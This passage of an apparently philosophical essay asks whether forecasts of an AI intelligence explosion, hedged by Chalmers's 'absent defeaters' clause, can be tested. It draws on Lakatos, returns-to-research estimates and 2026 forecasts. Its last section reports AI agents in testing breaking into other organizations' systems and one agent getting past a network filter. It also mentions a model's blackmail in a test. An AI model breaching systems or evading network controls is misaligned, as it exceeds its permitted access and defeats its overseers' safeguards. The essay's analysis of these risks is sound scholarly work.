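With AI, a developer could test a single step by giving a weaker and a stronger system the same task, such as designing a small model, with the same time, data and computing power, and comparing the models they produce. If the stronger system did no better, that would be evidence against the proportionality thesis at that level, and a war or ban could not explain the result.

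The choice of variable also matters. Hitchcock and Woodward point out that the total amount of water a plant receives is too coarse a measure to predict its height reliably, because a large amount poured on it on the last day of the season does not make it much taller. The amount per week predicts height better. "Design ability" may be too coarse in the same way. Two systems could have the same overall score, with one better at writing code and the other at choosing experiments, and their successors could differ a good deal.

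A bigger problem is that an experiment can cover only the systems that exist, not the dozens of later generations in Chalmers's argument. Woodward discusses Eric Veblen's study of New Hampshire elections between 1960 and 1972, which found that when the *Manchester Union Leader* moved from below-average to above-average favourable coverage of a candidate, the candidate's vote rose by 22 percent. Woodward accepts that relationships like this one can be causal and can explain, but he doubts that it would have survived if the very conservative newspaper had started to endorse liberals. He also expects that a newspaper many local voters disliked would have a smaller effect. A measured link between a system's design ability and the quality of its designs could likewise hold only over a similarly narrow range. It would refute the claim that there is no link, but give little support to a forecast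 about the 49th generation.

Hitchcock and Woodward describe how to extend a range by turning background conditions into variables. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall to its duration, and it holds only near the Earth's surface. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius, so they also cover a fall on Mars. Nobody has an equation that relates the best machine a system can design to the system's ability and its energy supply, but somebody could look for one in the same way. It would give the result for each level of supply, so nobody would have to decide whether an energy shortage is a defeater.

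Chalmers grants that a defender of Good's argument can say that AI design differs from teaching. Most obviously, a teacher has to work with the brain her pupil already has, while a designer can make the next machine larger or build it on a new plan. Chalmers also thinks it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting what is computationally possible. These are reasons to expect the limit for machines to be further away than the limit for teachers, but they do not show how quickly the gains would shrink on the way there. We have centuries of experience with teaching, including long stretches when little interfered with it, but machines have only begun to design other machines.

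## Lakatos's planet and the charge that the claim cannot be refuted

Nobody can yet check a forecast about the fiftieth generation of machines, and some critics say that no evidence could ever count against AI forecasts. This charge relies on a standard that the philosopher Karl Popper proposed in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), that a theory belongs to science only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All ravens are black" meets this standard because a single white raven would contradict it.

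Popper used falsifiability to distinguish science from non-science. He thought unfalsifiable claims could still be meaningful, and that some may be true. Calling a forecast unfalsifiable is therefore a different criticism from calling it false.

### Claims that something exists

Popper pointed out that "there are white ravens" fails his test because no observation could refute it. Finding a white raven would prove the claim, but somebody could examine a million black ravens and there might still be a white one on another island or in another century. The claim becomes testable once it names a place and a time. "There is a white raven in this aviary today" would be refuted if an inspector checked every bird and found them all black.

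"There will be superintelligence" has the same form as the claim about white ravens. It sets no deadline and names no place, so if superintelligence has not arrived by 2300, it may still arrive by 3000, or in another galaxy. Chalmers limits the place by talking about what people and their machines will create, and "within centuries" sets a rough time limit. If we use 300 years as a stand-in for "centuries", the three versions of the claim compare as follows.

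| Claim | Futures it rules out | Could anyone observe that it is false? |
|---|---|---|
| There will be superintelligence at some time | An endless future without superintelligence | No, because there is always more time |
| There will be superintelligence within 300 years | 300 years without superintelligence | Yes, at the deadline |
| Absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence within 300 years | 300 years with neither superintelligence nor a defeater | Only if they can also establish that there was no defeater |

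The undated claim has content, since it rules out an endless future in which superintelligence never comes. But nobody can refute it by observation, because nobody will ever have observed the whole of an endless future.

A deadline solves that problem, but the hedge creates a similar one. "If there are no defeaters, there will be superintelligence" is logically equivalent to "there will be superintelligence or there will be a defeater". To refute it, someone has to show that there was neither superintelligence nor a defeater. "There was a defeater" has the same form as "there are white ravens", and a supporter can assert it without saying what the defeater was or where to look for it.

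### The planet that strayed

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science and a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, showed how far such excuses can go with an invented story in his 1970 essay *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. In the story, a physicist who lives before Einstein uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly discovered small planet, but the planet strays from it.

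The physicist does not give up Newton's laws. He suggests that an unknown second planet is pulling the first one off course, and he calculates its mass and orbit. The second planet would be too small for existing telescopes to detect, so an astronomer spends three years getting a bigger one built. It shows no second planet. The physicist suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding the planet, and a research team sends up a satellite, which detects no cloud. He then suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, and the team sends up another satellite, which finds no magnetic field. He can propose yet another cause, or everyone can quietly forget the matter. Nobody concludes that Newton was wrong, yet if any of these searches had succeeded, physicists would have celebrated it as a triumph for his theory.

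Real astronomers have made the same move twice, with opposite results. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that place. Le Verrier later reported that Mercury's orbit was also slightly off and suggested that unseen matter near the Sun was responsible. Astronomers looked for a planet there for decades and never found one. In 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity.

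Let N stand for Newton's laws, C for "no other factor influences the planet" and O for "the planet follows the calculated path". The physicist's prediction has the form (N ∧ C) → O. If O is false, it follows only that N or C is false. Lakatos wrote, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that some theories forbid an event "only on the condition that no other factor […] has any influence on it". Observation can therefore refute N and C together, but not N alone. Nobody can observe that C is true, because C denies that there is an interfering factor anywhere in the universe. Earman and Roberts would say that C belongs to the calculation and not to Newton's laws, but the physicist would still have to choose between rejecting N and rejecting C.

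Lakatos meant the story as an objection to a simple reading of Popper, under which one conflicting observation can overthrow a theory. If Newton's physics does not meet that standard, a critic cannot dismiss a forecast about AI just because it contains a hedge.

Lakatos did not write about AI, but comparing his story with the intelligence explosion claim suggests that defeaters are easier to look for than the physicist's hidden causes. The physicist can propose a hidden cause anywhere in the universe, while a defeater has to act on researchers or machines, nearly all of them on Earth, within a few centuries. Wars, bans and power failures leave records. Defeaters that leave few traces are harder to find, such as one machine secretly sabotaging another's work, or a gradual loss of motivation that nobody wrote about.

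### Testing the hedge separately

Lakatos also described how scientists can test a hedge. They suggest a specific other factor that may be at work and look for it. If they test many such suggestions and refute them all, they may decide to accept the hedge, and the missed prediction then counts against the theory. Lakatos stressed that this is a risky decision, because the next factor on the list might be the real cause.

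The procedure suits AI research, where people can often supply what they suspect is missing. Suppose a company's systems stop getting better at designing their successors. Its managers blame a shortage of chips, but doubling the supply does not bring the gains back. They then blame a shortage of training data, and later a shortage of skilled staff, but supplying these does not help either. After several such failures, it is reasonable to conclude that nothing is interfering and that the returns to further work have fallen. In Chalmers's terms, the company has found a structural obstacle rather than a defeater.

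According to the encyclopedia, Popper commented on Lakatos's claim only briefly, in a 1974 footnote. But a rule in his 1934 book already covered the physicist's excuses. It allows scientists to protect a theory with an added assumption only if doing so makes the whole system more testable. Le Verrier's unknown planet met this condition because he said where to point the telescope, but merely saying that something must have disturbed the orbit does not.

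Lakatos wanted to judge a series of such changes as a whole rather than each one separately. He thought a series was healthy if the new assumptions predicted new facts and some of these predictions came true. He also thought that scientists rarely drop a theory until they have a better one. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades, but they treated it as a refutation of Newton only after Einstein explained it.

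These standards separate good excuses from bad ones when machine intelligence stops improving. Someone who blames a shortage of chips predicts that more chips will restart the gains, and a laboratory can test this. But saying that the researchers must have lacked motivation, with no evidence except the stall, gives a laboratory no prediction to test.

### Who has made the charge about AI

Most published charges of unfalsifiability concern forecasts that AI will kill everybody, not Chalmers's conclusion. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, arguing that AI is not alive and has no goals. He also called the position of those who believe it "non-scientific" and asked what their testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it and how anybody would know that a danger zone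 was near. He said that they mostly had no answer except that nobody can prove it won't happen.

Andreessen had money at stake. TIME, citing The Information, reported that his firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. His questions are fair to ask any forecaster. They also pose a problem for his own prediction that AI will not destroy the world, because nobody would survive to observe that it was false.

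Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the charge at greater length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and their essay opens by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. The essay criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like present methods will end up with alien preferences, and that once these systems are more powerful than humans, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

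Barnett and colleagues ask that a theory about future systems also make testable predictions about earlier ones. Without such predictions, they say, the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from a hostile superintelligence. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to foresee today's language models and then insisting that their theory had always been compatible with these models.

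A second argument in the essay is hard to reconcile with this charge. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI systems every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everybody, although the theory "would most naturally predict" that they would. They also examine six cases of bad behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, including blackmail by a model in a test, and argue that all six look human, not alien. If these observations count against the theory, it does make predictions about existing systems. The criticism would be stronger if Barnett and colleagues said instead that the evidence goes against the theory, or that its supporters keep changing what it predicts.

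Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the friendly behaviour to training. A company trains a chatbot until it says friendly things, so its friendliness is little evidence of what it would do with more power. Like the dust cloud in Lakatos's story, this explains why the expected observation is missing. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning could explain away a coworker's home-made cookies as part of a plot to poison the office. By Lakatos's standard, the explanation needs to be testable, for example by observing systems in situations where friendly behaviour would not serve them.

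One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated people who insist that only empirical evidence counts. The reply is partly right, since a theory can draw support from its account of how a process works. Nobody has watched a Moon-sized body hit an inhabited planet, but an astronomer who saw one approaching could predict the result from well-tested laws for each part of the process. Forecasters of superintelligence do not yet have such laws for how the ability to design machines grows.

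Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* concerns "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. These estimates range from 0 to 99 percent. If a researcher says 30 percent, neither survival nor extinction would show that she was wrong. The essay's test for a useful probability is whether the world can correct it. It contrasts P(doom) with John Graunt's 1662 estimate, based on London's parish records, of how many children died before the age of six. Anybody could check his figure against the next year's records.

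Chalmers's hedged conclusion is easier to refute than P(doom) because it does not assign a probability to superintelligence. A single future with neither defeaters nor superintelligence would refute it. His separate estimate that human-level AI is somewhat more likely than not by 2100 is open to the Cosmos Institute's objection.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* gives a more technical reason for doubting such numbers. It describes two ideal reasoners who use different formal languages, so that different stories about AI are simplest for each to state. They can give doom different probabilities, and current data cannot help anyone choose between their frameworks. Whether this also applies to Chalmers's claim depends on whether anything observable today distinguishes it from the view that machine intelligence will level off. The proportionality thesis does distinguish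 them, because it covers every step from one generation to the next, including steps that researchers can already study.

### The returns parameter

Economists who study AI research express diminishing returns as one number, r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort on it doubles. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers whether AI systems that take over AI research could cause an explosion through better software, without more chips. The answer depends heavily on r.

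Once AI systems do all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1, the next doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research, so the larger workforce finishes it in the same time as the last. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the research required and each doubling is quicker than the last, while if r is below 1, each is slower. Each doubling takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before.

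The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year. Seven doublings make the software 128 times as efficient, a little more than the hundredfold rise in intelligence that Chalmers uses to illustrate superintelligence.

| r | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64 years | about 790 years |
| 0.8 | 2 years | 12.5 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 7 years |
| 1.2 | 7.6 months | 5.1 years |
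| 3.6 | 1.6 months | 2.5 years |

Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in a companion report, with a middle estimate of 1.2. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, present estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The estimates fall on both sides of 1, with much of the probability above it. Ho and Whitfill place little trust in these estimates because they require data on research inputs and outputs, and existing measures of both are very imperfect.

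An r below 1 counts against predictions of an explosion, but it does not refute the hedged claim. At an r of 0.8, each round of improvement is slower than the last, yet the software passes a hundredfold gain in under 13 years. Total growth has no ceiling in this case, unlike in the example where gains halve each time. Under the table's assumptions, seven doublings take more than 300 years only if r is below about 0.45. Chalmers's premises are easier to refute than his conclusion, since the amplification premise allows only decades. At an r of 0.5, seven doublings would take 127 years, which is too slow for that premise but not for the conclusion's "within centuries".

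The calculation equates software efficiency with intelligence. It leaves out growth in chips or money, which would speed things up, and research that does not get faster with more researchers. Eth and Davidson discuss such obstacles, including the time that experiments and training runs take. They reply that better algorithms have made both more efficient in the past, so both could keep getting faster. They recommend watching for early signs of an explosion, which partly answers Andreessen's question about how people would know they were approaching a danger zone.

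### How strong the feedback is now

Eth and Davidson's r has a threshold of 1 only if AI systems do all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the strength of the feedback while humans are still doing much of it. They call growth a "self-sustaining acceleration" if AI's contribution to research is enough to speed up progress while every outside input, such as human labour and training compute, stays fixed. This requires that:

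return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power developers need to reach a given level of capability. The measure of capability here is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

They put the return to research, r, at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have each roughly tripled every year. They put the response of capability to efficiency at about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining factor, so they calculate that it would have to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would then raise research effort by about 15 percent, and the seven points from one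 tripling would triple research effort, which is what the next tripling requires.

To see whether AI systems have reached this level, Cunningham and colleagues compare Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Seven points would then raise research effort by a factor of about 1.9, short of the 3 needed to reach the threshold. Reaching it would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the 16 points.

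The authors conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They think the true value is probably below 9 percent, because the fourfold figure is very likely too high and the engineers' own work is only part of what goes into research.

If the return to research were 1.8 instead of 1, however, the threshold would fall to about 9 percent, and the feedback would already be at the critical level on the engineers' figure. Davidson and Houlden's range includes values well above 1.8. Cunningham and colleagues describe their calculation as very rough, so it is weak evidence that no self-sustaining acceleration has begun. They have better evidence that the feedback is getting stronger, because several measures have moved in the same direction. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, the models released in 2025 did better half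 the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

A measured acceleration could also mislead people who expect an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show how AI might cause a "growth spurt" that ends. If training a model consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can speed up only one of them, making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed by 45 percent. Making it infinitely efficient reduces the total by only 50 percent, because the other process still needs as much as before. A laboratory early in such a spurt could see quick gains and wrongly extrapolate them.

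The paper also separates technical limits from what it calls political and social barriers. It reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. It does not use Chalmers's terms, but its categories correspond closely to his. Diminishing returns and low ceilings are structural obstacles, and cancelled data centres are defeaters. The paper's case in which AI gets much better at optimising algorithms but not at broader work is a correlation obstacle. Compute shortages could again be either a defeater, if a town council refuses planning permission for a data centre, or a structural obstacle, if each advance needs more computing power than the world's economy can pay for.

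### Criticism that presupposes content

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the hypothesis is false, not that it is untestable, and says its falsity "should be uncontroversial". The hypothesis is that self-improving machines will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such extraordinary claims start with a low probability and need correspondingly strong evidence. This argument makes sense only if the hypothesis rules something out, because a claim that ruled nothing out would be certain to be true.

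One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish to catch are caught first. A billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Spending on agricultural research in developed nations rose by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 percent. The productivity of semiconductor research dropped eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014.

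These figures support an r well below what an explosion needs, though they come from industries where the products did not do the research. Chips kept doubling in capacity throughout the eighteen-fold drop because companies spent far more labour and money on them. Thorstad regards such increases as unsustainable, and for human researchers he is probably right. Eth and Davidson argue that AI systems could supply the extra labour themselves. So the disagreement is about whether better AI adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder, which Cunningham and colleagues are trying to measure.

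Thorstad also warns against projecting fast growth forward. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026. But growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Rapid progress in AI today is therefore weak evidence that such progress will last through many generations of machines.

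The warning is a stronger objection to an explosion than to the hedged claim. Thorstad calculates that at 2 percent growth a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, far too slow for an intelligence explosion. But at that rate a hundredfold rise takes about 233 years, so superintelligence would still arrive within centuries. Chalmers's conclusion could therefore be true even if Thorstad is right about the singularity hypothesis. It would be false only if growth were much slower still or stopped at a ceiling.

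### Results that would count against the claim

Evidence can reduce confidence in the hedged claim long before its deadline, even though no single result would refute it. Some results are evidence about whether machines have the capacity for repeated improvement, while others show only that something has held the research back. The sorting below applies Chalmers's definitions to economists' measures.

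| Result | Effect on the hedged claim |
|---|---|
| Governments ban large training runs, or companies pause them, as OpenAI did in 2026 | A delay, or a defeater if it lasts |
| Feedback stays below the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration, and progress continues at a slower rate | Compatible with the claim, but bad for forecasts of a sudden explosion |
| Progress speeds up for a few years | Some support, though it may be a growth spurt |
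| Over many generations r stays near 0.4, even after laboratories supply more chips and data | Strong evidence against the claim |
| More capable systems stop being any better at AI research | Strong evidence against the claim, unless a missing input explains it |
| AI improves quickly at optimising algorithms and hardly at all at other work | Evidence against the claim, if it continues |

The rows about inputs depend on somebody carrying out Lakatos's procedure. A laboratory that measured a low r could always blame a shortage of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could test this by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Using AI systems in place of some of the human researchers would make the experiment cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much faster they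 would go with twice the researchers, with twice the compute and with both. Managers' answers are weak evidence, but the experiment would show whether extra computing power restarts the gains.

If progress restarted, the claim would survive. But if each generation needed ten times as much computing power as the last, every restart would also be evidence of falling returns.

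## Forecasts that assume no slowdown, and the training pauses of 2026

Measurements of the returns to AI research are evidence about how far machines could improve one another if nothing stopped them, but they provide very little evidence about how likely something is to stop them. Prinz treated that likelihood as the main question in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2013), his contribution to the symposium on Chalmers's article. He argued that the likelihood of superintelligence depends on the likelihood of defeaters, and that a catastrophe will probably come first.

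Besides war, disease and environmental damage, Prinz considered the possibility that beings simulating us would destroy us. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that advanced civilizations may run so many detailed simulations of people like us that we are probably living in one. Prinz infers that if a singularity is likely at all, it has probably happened already, and that the superintelligent beings it produced are now simulating us and would destroy us before we could build a superintelligence that threatened them. Chalmers has some sympathy with Bostrom's argument, but he expects such beings to run millions of simulations at once, leave them running overnight and collect the statistics at the end. An unwatched simulation would pose little danger to them, so they would have little reason to end it.

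Chalmers did not estimate the risk of the more ordinary catastrophes, because he was content with a hedged conclusion that holds even if they happen. But anyone who wants to know whether to expect superintelligence needs an estimate of how likely defeaters are.

That estimate depends on what counts as a defeater. Awret (2012), the guest editor, reports in *Introduction*, a survey of the symposium, that the writer Pamela McCorduck thinks "structural defeaters" are more likely than motivational ones. In his article, Chalmers does not count structural obstacles as defeaters. If they are included, as in Awret's wording, defeaters become more likely and McCorduck's objection no longer counts against the hedged claim.

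### Hanson's complaint that the conclusion is too weak

Hanson thought Chalmers's conclusion was too easy to accept. According to Awret, Hanson agrees with all three premises but thinks long-run economic growth supports the conclusion better than Good's reasoning does. Growth has sped up before. The number of human foragers doubled about every hundred thousand years, farming populations about every thousand, and the industrial economy doubles about every fifteen. Another speed-up of similar size could produce as much growth in the next few centuries as humanity has had in the last hundred thousand years.

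Chalmers replied that Hanson had given no argument for such an enormous speed-up. The earlier speed-ups give some reason to expect one, though two cases are few to extrapolate from.

The two men also measure different things. Hanson measures what a whole civilization can do, and he thinks humanity today outperforms the people of a hundred thousand years ago on many mental tasks by as much as those people outperformed mice. If this collective ability counts as superintelligence, the hedged claim rules out little except futures in which growth nearly stops.

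Hanson's forecast needs a hedge less than Chalmers's does, although Hanson does not make this point himself. He extrapolates growth that continued through plagues, famines and two world wars, so the trend already includes the effects of considerable interference. Chalmers reasons from what machines could do and has to add those effects separately.

After reading Chalmers's reply, Hanson added another objection in *When Is "Soon"?*. He thinks Chalmers's worries about superintelligence make sense if a single machine in a basement becomes powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world. But "within centuries" also covers a gradual rise in which each generation is about as powerful as the next, and people have long managed conflicts between such generations. The hedged claim is true in both cases, so it can't help us decide which to prepare for.

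### From a conditional to an unconditional forecast

Prinz's point can be written as a formula. Let D stand for "there is a defeater" and S for "there will be superintelligence within centuries". P(S | ¬D) is the probability of superintelligence given that there is no defeater. Then:

P(S) = P(¬D) × P(S | ¬D) + P(D) × P(S | D)

Chalmers's argument supports a high value for P(S | ¬D). Prinz thinks P(¬D) is low. Both can be right, in which case P(S) depends mostly on the last term, the chance that superintelligence arrives despite a defeater. The earlier table on the length of Muehlhauser's list assumed this chance was zero, but a ban can end and a country can recover from a war.

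The next table uses invented numbers. It assumes that superintelligence is 90 percent likely if there is no defeater.

| Probability of no defeater | P(S) if a defeater always prevents superintelligence | P(S) if superintelligence still arrives in 30 percent of futures with a defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.87 |

In the first row, it matters far more whether defeaters are permanent than how well the machines would do without them.

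The formula also shows why it is better to treat the hedged claim as a conditional probability than as the plain conditional ¬D → S. The plain conditional is false only if there is neither a defeater nor superintelligence, so its probability is 1 − P(¬D) × P(¬S | ¬D). Suppose Prinz is right and a defeater is 95 percent likely, and that machines would reach superintelligence only one time in ten without one. The probability of the plain conditional is then 1 − 0.05 × 0.9, or 95.5 percent. It is nearly certain because the catastrophe Prinz predicts is so likely, even though the argument for it is bad. The conditional probability is only 10 percent, which reflects how weak the argument is.

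Chalmers made one forecast without a hedge, putting the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half. This commits him to the view that the probability of defeaters preventing it until then is below one half. He gave no such figure for superintelligence.

### Two recent forecasts and their conditions

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which an intelligence explosion takes place in 2027. Its forecasts centre on a milestone called the automated coder, an AI system that could do all the programming at a leading AI company. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, meaning he now thought it was as likely to come before mid-2028 as after.

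In August the project published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which estimates the date in three ways that give quite similar answers. One uses the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and another uses how much faster programmers work with AI. The forecasts are "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible".

This condition excludes wars and bans, as Chalmers's clause does, but it also excludes things nobody would call defeaters. A company that uses half its chips to serve customers is not improving its models as fast as is technically feasible. Read strictly, the condition has never been true of any company, so no missed date could count against the forecast. The forecasters presumably mean something looser, such as the pace companies would keep up if nobody deliberately slowed them down.

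The August update also estimates that real progress has been about 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*. At 80 percent, two years of progress in the scenario take two and a half real years. But this ratio does not separate lag caused by technical difficulty from lag caused by companies that could have gone faster. Only lag from technical difficulty counts against a forecast with this condition.

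The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, uses a different condition. It reports forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the institute's expert panel, known as LEAP. The institute asked each panelist for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. The median answers were 80 percent and 2050.

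The experts' forecast of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, whereas the AI Futures Project's forecast assumes only that nobody slows the work down. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2100, that wouldn't make the experts' forecast wrong, and a delay caused by a slowdown wouldn't make the AI Futures Project's forecast wrong.

| Future | AI Futures Project's date | Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute's 80 percent |
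|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works at full speed and the milestone arrives in 2080 | Evidence against it | Evidence against it | Evidence for it |
| Companies slow down on purpose and the milestone arrives in 2080 | No evidence either way | Evidence against it | Evidence for it |
| A war ends AI research for good | No evidence either way | No evidence either way | Evidence against it |
| Everyone works at full speed and the milestone never arrives | Evidence against it | No evidence either way | Evidence against it |

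None of these outcomes would strictly refute a median or a percentage. An arrival in 2080 would surprise someone whose median is 2050, but she also gave it some probability. The table shows only which outcomes should lower our confidence in each forecast.

By itself, the 2050 figure resembles the empty version of Chalmers's claim, "there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it", because it would not be wrong if AGI never arrived. It still has content, since it can be wrong about when AGI arrives. The institute also published the probability of the condition, which lets readers calculate an unconditional forecast. For a panelist who gave both median answers, the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. Her unconditional median date is later than 2050. It is the date by which AGI has arrived in 62.5 percent of the futures in which it comes before 2100,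 since 0.8 × 0.625 is 50 percent. This is only a rough guide to the panel as a whole, because the two medians need not come from the same person.

The AI Futures Project would have to estimate how likely companies are to go as fast as they can, and how long a slowdown would last if they did not. Some of its members' other work makes a slowdown more likely. The project has also published a proposal for "pacing the frontier", and if companies adopt it, they will not be going as fast as they can.

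Headlines often leave such conditions out. A later AI Futures update has the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" in its title, with no condition attached. The institute's heading gives 2050 as the median forecast for when AGI will occur, and a reader has to look at the survey question to learn that the forecast assumes AGI occurs before 2100.

### Reading the hedge as "normally"

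Some philosophers take "ceteris paribus" to mean "normally" rather than "provided nothing interferes". Schurz holds that "birds normally can fly" implies that a bird very probably can fly, so the claim would be false if most birds could not. He explains this by evolution. Living things have mechanisms that keep them in working order, and those whose mechanisms often fail die out, so most of the ones we meet are in their normal state. He extends this explanation to products of cultural evolution, such as machines and institutions.

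The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn bases normality on what a person expects. Conditions are normal if she does not disbelieve in them at all, and the more firmly she disbelieves in them, the more exceptional they are. A hedged law is then a claim about what she expects in normal conditions, which may differ from what she expects in exceptional ones.

Neither account fits every hedged law. The conditions Cartwright has in mind for many laws of physics are rare, and physicists may have to build special equipment to produce them.

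Schurz's reading is hard to apply to Chalmers's claim because it needs many cases. There are many birds, and most can fly, but there is only one twenty-first century in which superintelligence might appear. A forecaster could instead look at other technologies that governments or companies might have stopped, but her answer would depend on which ones she picked. Nuclear weapons spread despite efforts to stop them, while supersonic passenger flights ended in 2003 and had not returned twenty years later.

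Centuries without a defeater may be abnormal even if most years have none. Suppose each year has a 99 percent chance that nothing stops AI research worldwide, whatever happened the year before. The chance of two such years in a row is 98 percent, but the chance of three hundred in a row is only about 5 percent. If the yearly chance is 99.9 percent, the chance of three hundred in a row is about 74 percent. "Normally" could therefore fairly describe the conditions assumed by a forecast for 2028 but poorly describe those assumed by one for 2300.

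Schurz's explanation does fit one kind of defeater. If one company stops training, its competitors can overtake it and hire its researchers, so competition tends to keep the industry going. Competition offers no protection against a disaster that stops all the companies at once.

Spohn's reading can apply to a single event, since a person can have expectations about something that happens only once. But "normally, there will be superintelligence within centuries" is a stronger claim than Chalmers was willing to make, because anyone who asserts it does not expect a defeater. If Prinz is right, we should expect a catastrophe, and the normality claim is false. Chalmers's answer to Prinz on ordinary catastrophes was "Perhaps so, perhaps not", which would make no sense if his clause meant "normally".

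### What stopped in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training in response. OpenAI gave further details in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic had discovered that its own models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests, and described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

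OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026), instead linked it to incidents over the summer.

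| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, described 31 August | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, by 25 September | All other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it is confident that it has additional safeguards |

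On 12 September, between the August pauses and the September one, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. He hoped to gain an extra year or two. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

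All of these stops are motivational in Chalmers's sense, because the companies had the staff, chips and money to continue and chose not to. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This was not even a temporary defeater, because Chalmers's definition concerns the creation of intelligent systems, not their release, and OpenAI had already built the model.

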